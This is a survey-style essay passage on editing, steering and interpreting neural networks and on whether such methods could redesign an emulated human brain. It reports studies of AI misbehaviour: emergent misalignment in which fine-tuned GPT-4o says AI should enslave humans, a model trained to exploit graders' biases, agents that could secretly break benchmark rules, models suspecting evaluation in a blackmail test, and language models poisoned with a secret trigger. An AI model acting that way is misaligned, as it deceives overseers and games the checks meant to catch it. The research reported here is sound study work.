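Individual edits leave small errors in the weights, and the errors accumulate. In Yang and colleagues' test, the success rate fell to about 10 per cent after 1,000 edits in a row. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two standard methods broke down after 2,000 edits, and the edited models lost general language ability as well as the new facts. But a model can absorb 10,000 edits if an editor calculates them all at once.

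Liu and colleagues traced the difference to how far the weights drift. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the possible drift grows in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit tries to protect the earlier ones, it grows with the logarithm. When all the edits are calculated together from the original weights, it stays below a fixed limit. They then derived a formula that updates the weights after each new edit and gives exactly the result of calculating all the edits so far together. (The equivalence is exact for a single edited layer.) These are their results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights:

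| Edits so far | New facts given | New facts given when reworded | Unrelated facts unchanged | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

The method prevents the collapse, but the other columns are less encouraging. The model fails to give half of the new facts when someone rewords the question, and most of its answers to unrelated questions in this test change. The results were better on a second set of facts, where after 10,000 edits the model answered 84.5 per cent of reworded questions correctly and kept 37.2 per cent of its unrelated answers. As of late 2026, an editor can make thousands of changes without ruining a model, but can't yet confine each change to its target.

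### Steering

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and usually leaves the weights alone. An analyst picks a direction *d* that stands for some property and adds it to the activations *h* at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* *d*

The number *α* sets the strength. The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder, a probe, or the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) note in *Transmuting prompts into weights* that updating the weights can control a model's behaviour in a similar way.

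The best-known demonstration used the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held the feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to this version for a day, and it brought up the bridge in almost any conversation, even where the bridge was irrelevant. The demonstration shows that the feature has roughly the causal effect its label suggests, but also that adjusting it gives only imprecise control.

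In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers. They scored each answer on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, fine-tuning came next, and sparse autoencoders were well behind. Steering involves a trade-off, since a small *α* has little effect and a large one damages the text.

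Prompting draws on the model's existing language abilities, including its ability to work out where a concept belongs, while an added direction is applied with equal strength in every sentence. The same explanation applies to Cohen and colleagues' result about facts. An emulated person could also be told things, so for many purposes conversation might work as well as writing to the brain. The direct methods would be worth using where words don't work, as with a phobia that the person already knows is irrational.

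### Fine-tuning and its side effects

Fine-tuning, by far the most common way of changing a language model, means training a finished network a little further on new examples. Gradient descent determines the individual weight changes, so nobody has to understand how the network works internally to change it.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* how far the effects of such a change can spread. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model responds to a request for code by writing code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. Nothing in the examples concerned morality or AI. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, recommending dangerous acts or saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected. In a control experiment,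 where the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same kind of code but didn't become malicious in general.

The control shows that the code alone didn't cause the change. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of person who would write such code for an unsuspecting user. A group at OpenAI later found a feature, normally active on text about morally dubious characters, that became stronger in models altered in this way. Adding the feature's direction to a normal model made the model malicious, and subtracting it from an altered model reduced the effect. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour also undid most of the damage.

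This is one of the better cases of understanding leading to a correct prediction about a change. But the analysts found the feature after the unexpected result, by comparing models from before and after the fine-tuning. Nobody had predicted from examining GPT-4o that fine-tuning it on insecure code would make it hostile.

### Has understanding produced a more capable system?

Editing facts and shifting moods are far from adding an ability, and the most striking recent gain came from a repair. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, often repeated itself until it ran out of space. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes how a group at MIT gave the model's weights to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's large model, and let it run Qwen on a few batches of practice problems. Astra traced the repetition to a single direction written by blocks in layers 15 and 19, and removed it by changing 0.016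 per cent of the weights. Qwen's score on 500 maths problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7 per cent to between 51 and 58 per cent by different means. It changed only the output stage, making Qwen's choice of words more random and adjusting the scores of "Wait" and of the token that ends its reasoning. Greater randomness alone brought the score to about 21 per cent. Neither edit taught Qwen any mathematics; it already had the ability, but a fault was hiding it. Kundu also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck, but no edit helped. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) report in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that the original gain shrinks sharply when users change how the model samples its words.

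Repairs of small control networks are more impressive. Kundu gave Claude the weights of a network that never got its car up a hill in a simulation, and one round of edits raised its success rate from 0 to 100 per cent. A network that left a lunar lander hovering went from 0 to 85.6 per cent. But all the repaired networks ended up using textbook control methods. Claude relied mainly on knowledge of the task and needed much less knowledge of the network. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding that Astra rebuilt the whole strategy when repairing game-playing networks, while Claude made small edits. Rebuilding would not count as a minimal intervention under Gurushankar and Grover's definition.

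Goworek and colleagues tested a task that has no textbook method. They asked Astra to write the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, without any training or images. Its networks got 49.6 per cent right on average, compared with 82.0 per cent for comparing each image with the average image of each digit, and 96.7 per cent for ordinary training. Most of what people value in a mind is more like recognising digits than steering a car up a hill, because nobody can write down the rule for it.

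Analysts have also turned networks into programs. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and automatically extracted a working Python program from 32 of them. Goworek and colleagues had two language models translate a network that plays the brick-breaking game Breakout into Python. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested and matched its average score. Astra had written that network's weights by hand-like rules, so it was much easier to read than a trained one. The translation revealed that the network ignores the bricks, which would show a designer what to add. An extracted program is therefore a good starting point for redesign, but it is no more capable than the network it came from.

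Circuits found in transformers have influenced new designs more directly. Many transformers contain heads that complete repeated patterns, so that after "A B … A" they predict "B". In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2023), Fu, Dao and colleagues tested for this ability in a kind of network that processes long texts without attention, using less computation. Existing versions failed, so they designed a new layer that passed, and language models built from it came close to transformers of similar size. The finding about mechanisms improved the design by reducing the computation needed for an ability that transformers already had.

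The case that comes closest to new knowledge is in chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the activations of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play far better than any person, for directions linked to its choice of plans. They kept those that were unusual in human games and that they could teach to another network. Then they showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated each idea, together with AlphaZero's moves. All four did better afterwards on new positions of the same kind, though with only four players and no comparison group, some of the gain may have come from practice. The players learned by studying examples, without any direct change to their synapses, and AlphaZero itself was not changed.

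These gains are small compared with those from more computing power, more data and better training. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that 60 to 95 per cent of the recent improvement in language models came from using more computing power, and the rest from better algorithms. Their figures don't show how many of those algorithms came from studying circuits, but few well-known ones did. Goworek and colleagues suspect that even Astra's skill at writing weights is a by-product of further training on tasks such as coding, since the MIT group reported it before OpenAI did.

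### Which changes to an emulated brain might come first

Nobody has an emulated brain to edit, so these predictions are inferred from the cases above. Steering mood looks like the easiest change. Operators could record the same person's brain activity when calm and when anxious, subtract one average from the other, and push the activity along the difference. Steering could be more selective than the drugs that already shift mood, and easier to stop. As with the bridge, the effect would probably also appear where it isn't wanted, and a strong push would probably impair thinking in general.

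Repairs may come nearly as early, at least where a fault interferes with abilities that are otherwise intact. Seizures are a good candidate, because Gurushankar and Grover point to research on which links to cut in epileptic brain networks. As with Qwen's repetition, several different changes might work, and the operators wouldn't need to understand the affected abilities.

Changing a single memory looks possible but messy. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that an operator could override a memory without finding where the brain stores it. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the person would then hold inconsistent beliefs. For example, someone whose memory of a wedding was changed from Paris to Rome might still remember leaving for the honeymoon from a church in Paris. The brain would also keep learning from the altered memory.

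Adding new abilities looks like the hardest kind of change. Writing weights directly has worked where the designer already knew a method for the task, and nobody knows a method for being a better scientist. Artificial networks have gained abilities mostly through training. The counterpart in an emulation would be teaching the person or altering the brain's learning rules. If emergent misalignment occurs in brains, teaching could change the person in unintended ways. An operator who trained an emulated salesperson to conceal defects might also make that person less honest with friends, and would notice only by testing behavior unrelated to selling.

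## AI systems as the analysts

Most of the analysis described so far went only as fast as people could work. Researchers have spent almost three years on how a one-layer network adds two numbers. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 11.7 million features in use, and a person spending ten minutes on each would need about a thousand working years to look at them all. AI systems might still be able to do this work even if it would take people too long. Shulman hoped for something similar from a million emulated scientists, but language models already exist and do part of this job.

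### Labelling features and explaining circuits

*Towards Monosemanticity* and its successors depend on language models to name features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a typical procedure:

1. Measure how strongly a feature responds to each token in 50,000 short passages, on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Show a language model five of the passages with the strongest responses and ask what the feature detects.
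3. Give only that description to a second model and ask it to predict the feature's strength on every token of ten other passages, five with strong responses and five chosen at random.
4. Calculate the correlation between predicted and real strengths, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the label is useless.

Networks with random weights can also produce features that score well. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a rule can score well on OpenAI's benchmark for this method without using the labels, because the benchmark lists the strongest passages first. A rule that simply predicts activity on the first five passages reached a correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4, predicting from the labels, had reached 0.160. When Chen cut passages from ordinary text at random points, the best rule that ignored the labels scored only 0.015. A model using the labels scored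 0.331, which fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among features. The labels therefore carry real information, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in a feature's activity.

Agents can also explain circuits. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small transformers with known algorithms and told them which parts mattered. For each part, the agent observed its activity, proposed a role, and tested the proposal by ablation or patching. The best agent picked the right role from five categories for 79 per cent of parts. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 44 per cent. Another agent worked out the whole task for 83 per cent of the circuits. The agents did worse at describing the parts in writing, scoring at most 0.59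 out of 1. The better agents usually started with sensible hypotheses but went wrong later because their tests were incomplete or their code failed.

Scores on circuits from published research are harder to trust. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations of six such circuits with those of human experts, and the agent looked competitive. But its underlying model seemed to have memorised at least one of the papers. The experts were also sometimes wrong. They had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous token, but it attended mostly to that token in only 42 per cent of 150 new examples. The agent also did no better than a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once, so being able to design its own experiments gave it no measurable advantage.

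### Putting activations into words

A newer approach is to train a language model to describe another model's activations directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained models to answer any question about a set of activations. The answers are easy to read, but *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

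At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without labelled answers. One copy of the model receives an activation *h* and writes a few paragraphs about it. A second copy sees only those paragraphs and has to reproduce the activation as *ĥ*. Training rewards text that makes the reproduction accurate, which they measure as

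share explained = 1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Their models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this reward requires the text to be true or even readable, so they first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary passages.

The descriptions have helped explain real behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

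Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a description could guide a change. They gave Claude the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. Claude then rhymed on "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. The researchers had used a plain-English description to correctly predict the effect of an untried change, but this way of editing is far from dependable.

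The descriptions contain made-up details. For example, a description of a text about a royal dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read them for recurring themes and check the conclusions by other means. In a harder trial, they gave an AI agent a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to please its graders by exploiting their supposed biases. With the descriptions, agents could find this cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. However, descriptions from a later layer didn't reveal the cause, and those from the better layer didn't help agents find significantly more of the model's individual bad habits.

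### Reading raw weights

In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT group that had repaired Qwen, reported that GPT-6 Astra could tell what a small network had been trained to do by looking at its weights. Given 17,253 numbers and no tools, it was 99 per cent confident in identifying a network that plays Breakout. Goworek and colleagues repeated the test on four games, and both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game 12 times out of 12. When the weights were shuffled, the models did no better than chance.

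This is less impressive than it sounds, because each input to these networks stands for one square of the board and one kind of object, so the first layer is almost a picture of the game. Goedecke (2026) drew that picture with three lines of code in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, and the paddle is visible along the bottom row. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on new games, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

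Ahmed tested how much of the reading was reasoning by removing the labelled inputs. He trained small image-recognition networks of about 125,000 weights on five sets of pictures, pasted every weight into a prompt as text, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 what the network had learned. Claude had no tools and couldn't run the network. Using the running statistics stored in one network, it correctly calculated that training had stopped after about three steps. It also named CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle pictures, with 90 and 92 per cent confidence for the two networks trained on it.

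Then Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, which leaves the network's ability intact. Claude still saw that four outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the usual CIFAR-10 order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. It also mistook a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.57 per cent accuracy for an animal classifier, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Claude had read the edges of the network but supplied the meaning from memory. Most of these tests were single runs on one model, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be beyond any reader, so Ahmed's result doesn't show what an analyst with a computer could do.

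Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested whether the AI system Astra could find relationships planted in neural networks. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, and planted a relationship in some of them, such as a risk that climbs once a laboratory value passes 6. Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457 weights. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and never reported a planted relationship in 21 runs on networks without one. It did just as well when the tool gave it only the network's predictions and hid the weights.

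There, running a small network on chosen inputs was enough to find out what it did, and access to its internals added nothing. But a planted relationship between inputs and outputs can be found by running the network. Someone who wants to rebuild a network also needs to know which internal parts produce the relationship and what else those parts do.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, come closer to testing redesign. Their 42 tasks cover reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks, and each score combines success with the damage done elsewhere:

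score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × computing used)

Every factor runs from 0 to 1. *Damage* is the loss of performance on unrelated tests, and a 10 per cent loss cuts the score by a fifth. An agent that broke the rules, for instance by secretly using gradient descent, scored zero until someone reviewed the run. Nobody had reviewed these runs yet, so the scores are lower limits.

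| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what a network does | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Writing a network from nothing | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing a faulty network | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognising an impossible edit | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The fourth row matters most for redesign. Some of the requested edits would unblock a skill the network already had, and others would need knowledge it had never learned. Claude did no better than chance at telling these apart, and GPT-6.1-sol did worse. An analyst who can't tell a blocked skill from a missing one doesn't know whether to attempt a small repair or a redesign.

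Goworek and colleagues asked Astra which of two small language models they had poisoned to produce gibberish after a secret trigger word. Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs when they had poisoned the model throughout training and in 7 of 10 when they had done so afterwards. It never found the trigger word or described the gibberish.

### Changes in the field's aims

In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of having methods by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems in a model. By late 2026 Anthropic was using its description models in audits before release, but reliable detection was still difficult. On 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions indicated in more than 5 per cent of transcripts that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Claude wrote down such suspicions that often on only one test, a blackmail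 scenario, and there a plain reading of its answers caught more cases than the descriptions did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the measure as useful for comparisons, not as an estimate of what Claude believes.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it would stop trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, because that work had advanced too slowly and gave researchers little feedback about whether they were on the right track. The team had already found that simple probes were better than sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful requests. It would now pick specific safety problems and judge its methods by measurable progress on them. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied the same month that full understanding was still worth pursuing, and pointed to progress such as the sparse, readable networks his group had trained.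 Barez and colleagues now list the pragmatic, ambitious and automated approaches as separate orientations within the field.

DeepMind's choice to stop trying to describe the whole computation is sensible for safety, because a detector can be useful without explaining anything. But that description is what a redesigner would most want. Amodei's goal doesn't include it either, since people can detect a fault without knowing how to build something better.

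### How quickly the analysts are improving

These results become outdated quickly. Goworek and colleagues also tried older models on the game-playing networks. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly guessed, answering "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 networks right, but the Breakout networks it wrote scored only about 31 points. Astra, which OpenAI released in September, averaged 457.

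An emulation's operator would also need an analyst that can tell whether its own explanation is right, and the evidence that AI systems can do this is less encouraging. The agents that Khan and colleagues tested struggled most with checking. Astra mostly concluded that the language model poisoned after training had learned to stop writing early, when it had learned to write gibberish. Nobody has yet shown that the ability to check explanations improves as fast as the ability to read and write weights.

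### Prediction without insight

Even if AI analysts become good enough, The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* warns that they may supply accurate predictions that nobody can learn from. It contrasts such predictions with Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve spike, which used four variables to predict the spike's shape and also explained it. Neuroscientists now train transformers on brain recordings. One group then fitted a sparse autoencoder to such a transformer to find out what it had learned, so the group was studying two opaque systems, the brain and the transformer.

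The essay's best evidence comes from Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. The transformer predicted the planets' positions very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces behind the orbits, its answers made no sense and implied different laws of gravity for different subsets of the data. It had learned many local shortcuts that worked for the solar systems it had seen.

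Redesign doesn't strictly require a human to understand the emulation. It requires a description short enough for some analyst to use, and an AI system could use one that runs to a million pages. A system that only predicted the emulation's behavior accurately would add little except speed, because an operator can already make a change in a copy and watch what happens. A useful analyst would propose good changes that nobody has tried. Vafa's transformer would fail at that, since its predictions were accurate for orbits like those in its training data, and redesign means going beyond the range of brains that anyone has recorded.

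An AI analyst should be tested on how well it predicts the effects of changes unlike those it learned from. Someone else should choose the changes, and the analyst should commit to its predictions before anyone runs the altered copies of the emulation. An analyst that passed would be worth using even if people couldn't understand its explanations.

People would still have to decide what counts as an improvement. The MIT group could leave Astra to work on Qwen because a score on maths problems showed whether the edit had worked, but there is no such score for a person. If an AI system improved an emulated person's memory by a change that no one could follow, the operators would know only that memory had improved and that the other traits they had tested were unchanged. They could miss that the person had grown colder towards their children. A readable account of the change would show them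 where to look. AI analysts can sometimes supply one, as when Astra and Claude turned a game-playing network into a short Python program that matched its every move. So far they have managed this mainly with networks that language models had originally written as programs.

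## What carries over from artificial networks to an emulated brain

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic whose early work helped start mechanistic interpretability, spoke by video to a large neuroscience conference in 2026. According to one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if people can't understand language models, they probably can't understand brains either. This is hard to dispute for living brains, but an emulated brain would share many of the features that make language models easier to study, so Olah's comparison might not hold for it.

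### The advantages on Olah's list

Olah's earlier essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), lists six advantages of working on artificial networks and adds a seventh that concerns ethics.

| Advantage of an artificial network | Would an emulation have it? |
|---|---|
| Analysts can record every unit's response to any number of inputs | Yes, but more slowly |
| They know the strength of every connection, not just the wiring | Yes |
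| Many units share the same weights, so there are few distinct units to study | No |
| They can compute the input that excites a chosen unit most | Partly |
| They can switch off, set or rewrite any part | Yes |
| Everyone can study exactly the same network | Yes |
| Nobody has to weigh an animal's suffering against the results | No |

Recording from an emulated brain would be slower than recording from an artificial network because a person takes time to look at things. Researchers often record how every unit in an artificial network responds to millions of inputs. An emulated person who saw a new picture every half second would need almost six days without sleep to see a million. Operators could divide the pictures among a hundred copies, each of which would finish in less than an hour and a half of simulated time, and they could restart any copy that got tired.

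More recording may not help much by itself. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that neuroscientists still lack a theory linking computation to intelligent behaviour, despite a decade of much better recordings. Ba thinks such theories have become harder to reach as researchers have moved away from highly structured experiments with controlled variables. An emulation's operators could study natural behaviour without giving up control, because they could rerun a minute of free behaviour with one variable changed.

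The ability to rewrite parts is the advantage that matters most for redesign. He and colleagues note that replacing the brain's internal response to one input with its response to another, as in activation patching, is often technically infeasible in a living brain. In an emulation it would be routine. Olah also cites a much more demanding edit, in which researchers rebuilt a large piece of an image-recognition network from scratch and spliced it into the model. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes one such rebuild. Researchers computed the ideal input for each unit, looked at the photographs that excited it most, and found a family of units that seemed to detect curves, each at a different orientation. Tests with drawings of curves confirmed this. The researchers then wrote the weights of a new circuit by hand, and it reproduced the main behaviour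 of the trained one. This is a stricter test than ablation, because a replacement based on a wrong explanation will probably misbehave. Operators could run it on any part of an emulation that they thought they understood.

An emulated brain would be harder to analyze than an image network because its neurons don't share weights. An image network usually applies each small detector at every position in the picture, so thousands of its units have identical weights and an analyst has to understand only one of them. Olah estimates that the early visual layers of one well-studied network have about 1,000 distinct units. The corresponding part of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, each with its own synapses, and an emulation would reproduce all of them.

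Computing an ideal input may not carry over to an emulated brain. Researchers start with random noise and use gradient descent to adjust it until a chosen unit responds strongly. If the result is a whole dog's head, the unit responds to more than an ear or a patch of fur. Gradient descent works best when small changes in the input cause small changes in the response, but a neuron's spike is all or nothing. Neuroscientists can't compute gradients in a living brain, so they train an artificial network to predict a neuron's responses and find the ideal picture for that network. Olah doubts that this shows what causes the neuron to respond, because the picture may contain things that affect the network but not the neuron. Operators of an emulation could check by erasing parts of the picture and showing it again to the same saved state.

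### What makes a brain harder

Mineault and colleagues estimate that a brain has at least a hundred times as many synapses as the largest transformers have weights. Every method takes more resources on a larger system, and methods such as attribution graphs already run into difficulty on smaller ones.

Loops make circuits hard to trace, but Mineault and colleagues point out that they also make it easier to treat a network as a dynamical system, meaning one whose state changes according to fixed rules. Transformers have no natural description of this kind. To understand the fly's compass, for example, an analyst needs to know where the bump of activity can rest and what moves it, but doesn't have to follow each signal. So neuroscientists have tools for understanding loops, at least in circuits as simple as the compass.

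Slow states inside cells could make an emulated brain much harder to analyse, or only slightly harder. Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind and now runs the non-profit Convergent Research, discussed them with Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. An animal that repeatedly sees a flash and then feels a puff of air in its eye learns to blink at the right moment, and some cells in the cerebellum seem to store the length of the delay in the cell body, not in their synapses. Marblestone still thinks that most of the chemistry inside cells does jobs that a computer does in one step, such as changing a connection's strength. If he is right, an analyst looking for the brain's algorithms could ignore most of that chemistry. Operators could test this by freezing one chemical process at a time in copies of the emulation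 and seeing what changed.

An emulated brain would keep learning while researchers studied it, a problem that developers of language models mostly avoid. Any analysis would describe a saved state. If researchers spent a year using copies to develop an improvement, they would then have to apply it to a brain that had changed since they saved it, or return the person to the saved state and erase a year of learning and memories. They could pause the person instead, but the person would then miss a year with family and friends.

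Nobody has a full record of how a person's brain came to be as it is. According to *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), an artificial network's properties depend on its architecture (how its units can connect), its training data, its learning rule and its objective (the quantity that training tries to improve). Developers have records of all four, so Anthropic's researchers could trace Claude's stray Russian answers to its training data. The operators of an emulated brain would have no such record of the person's childhood. They would also have no copy saved at age ten to compare with the adult, as OpenAI's researchers compared models from before and after fine-tuning. They could, however, log everything from the day of the scan onwards.

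Finally, the subject might suffer. Olah was glad not to have to decide whether an experiment justified an animal's pain, and he also thought people should ask whether artificial networks might someday deserve moral consideration. With an emulated person, that question would arise immediately. Detecting a small improvement in memory could take thousands of runs, and if emulated people have experiences, someone would live through each one. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) cites reports of people who felt despair or shame when doctors stimulated parts of the midbrain and hypothalamus. Restoring a saved state would erase the memory of such a feeling, but the person would still have had it. If operators accepted limits like those that ethics boards place on human research, they could run only a small fraction of the experiments that full access makes possible.

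### What might make a brain easier

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) had no doubt that a trained image-recognition network is far easier to understand than a human brain, because researchers have all the information about the network and can run any experiment on it. An emulation would largely remove that difference in access. Lillicrap and Kording also allowed that real brains might have properties that make them easier to understand than artificial networks, such as strong modularity, approximate linearity and high noise.

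Noise could make an emulated brain easier to describe. A brain that works reliably despite noise can't depend on tiny differences in voltage or timing, so a description can leave them out. Linearity would also help, because the effects of different parts would add up and an analyst could study the parts one by one.

The evidence for modularity in the brain is fairly good at the scale of whole regions. According to He and colleagues, one area responds selectively to faces and a set of areas is devoted to language. Some people with brain damage lose much of their language but can still do mathematics, find their way around and reason about what others are thinking. Mineault and colleagues add that neurons with similar responses tend to lie close together, while artificial networks seem to store information in a more tangled way. Estimates of the share of language-model units that respond to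 only one kind of thing range from 0 to 35 per cent.

Operators of an emulation would therefore start with a rough map, which analysts of a new language model don't have. The map has gaps because, as He and colleagues note, some regions serve many functions. It also shows where abilities are located but not how they work.

### A design that the brain carries with it

Patel asked Marblestone why a complete map of a brain would explain anything, when developers can see every weight of a language model and still can't say why it is intelligent. Marblestone answered that developers do have one kind of explanation, because they know the model's architecture, learning rule, starting weights and training data. He wants neuroscientists to describe brains in the same terms, and thinks they don't need to know how a brain represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Patel objected that developers know these things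 from building the model, not from reading its weights.

The objection is right about language models. A file of weights holds the results of training, but the objective and the learning rule are in separate code. A brain has no separate code, so the machinery that changes its synapses must be in its own cells, and the circuits that mark outcomes as good or bad must be in the same head. A detailed enough map of a brain therefore includes the equivalent of its training code.

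Marblestone expects the reward signals to be the most informative part. His Asterisk essay, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, builds on the work of Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem". The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the cerebellum, starts with little useful knowledge and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the reflexes and rewards that determine what the learning subsystem learns. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to talk, although both learn with much the same kind of cortex.

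Surveys of cell types fit this picture. *Scientists unveil first complete cellular map of adult mouse brain* (Siegel, 2023) describes an atlas that sorted 32 million cells into more than 5,300 types. Chen and Macosko report that cell types are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. They think the cortex gained capacity by repeating a template, much as developers enlarge an artificial network, while the deep regions gained functions by adding new kinds of cell. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order and in step with breathing, so that food stays out of the airway. An animal can't learn this by trial and error, so its genes have to specify the wiring. Marblestone thinks this usually takes distinct cell types, whose surface proteins cause the right pairs to form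 synapses when they touch.

Researchers have already found some objectives in animals without having a design document. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each signalling to a different compartment of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, certain dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches the bird's memory of its tutor's song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal and the song stays as it is.

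Smigrodzki thought AI designers could ignore the deep regions because those regions mainly regulate the gut and other bodily functions. If Marblestone is right, they matter much more than that. But even if the brain needs them to learn in infancy, an adult might reason perfectly well from minute to minute without them.

A count of cell types shows where the inherited design is, but not what it does. Marblestone concedes that someone who only simulates a brain from the bottom up won't learn its learning algorithm from the wiring map. The map helps researchers rule out candidate algorithms that they bring from elsewhere, often from AI, but nobody yet knows whether the cortex does anything like backpropagation. Marblestone also suspects that evolution switches on different objectives at different stages of development. A scan of an adult might miss objectives that were active only earlier, possibly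 including those involved in learning to speak.

An emulation would have one thing that a map lacks. To make it learn, its builders would have to include the local rules by which each synapse changes, so the operators would know these rules from the start. What they wouldn't know is what the rules achieve together. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) contains a proposal for finding out. Researchers would guess an objective for a circuit, calculate how gradient descent on that objective would change each synapse, and compare the result with the changes that actually happen. They would repeat this with other guesses until one fitted. A simple measure of fit is

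similarity = −(Δ*w* · *g*) / (|Δ*w*| |*g*|)

where Δ*w* is the list of actual changes and *g* is the list of slopes of the guessed objective, one for each synapse. A value of 1 means that the synapses moved in exactly the direction that improves the objective fastest, and 0 means no relation.

A good fit to one set of changes doesn't show that an objective is the right one, because for any Δ*w* someone can write down an artificial objective that scores exactly 1. The test is whether the same objective predicts the changes in situations the researchers didn't use to choose it. If the brain's learning doesn't follow the gradient of any objective, no sensible guess at one will pass this test.

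### A short recipe for a large brain

The claim that a few principles explain the brain draws much of its appeal from the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes

Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is four times as large because it allows a whole byte for each base pair. By one of Nowinski's estimates, a list of a person's synapses takes about 2 petabytes:

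2 petabytes / 775 megabytes ≈ 2.6 million

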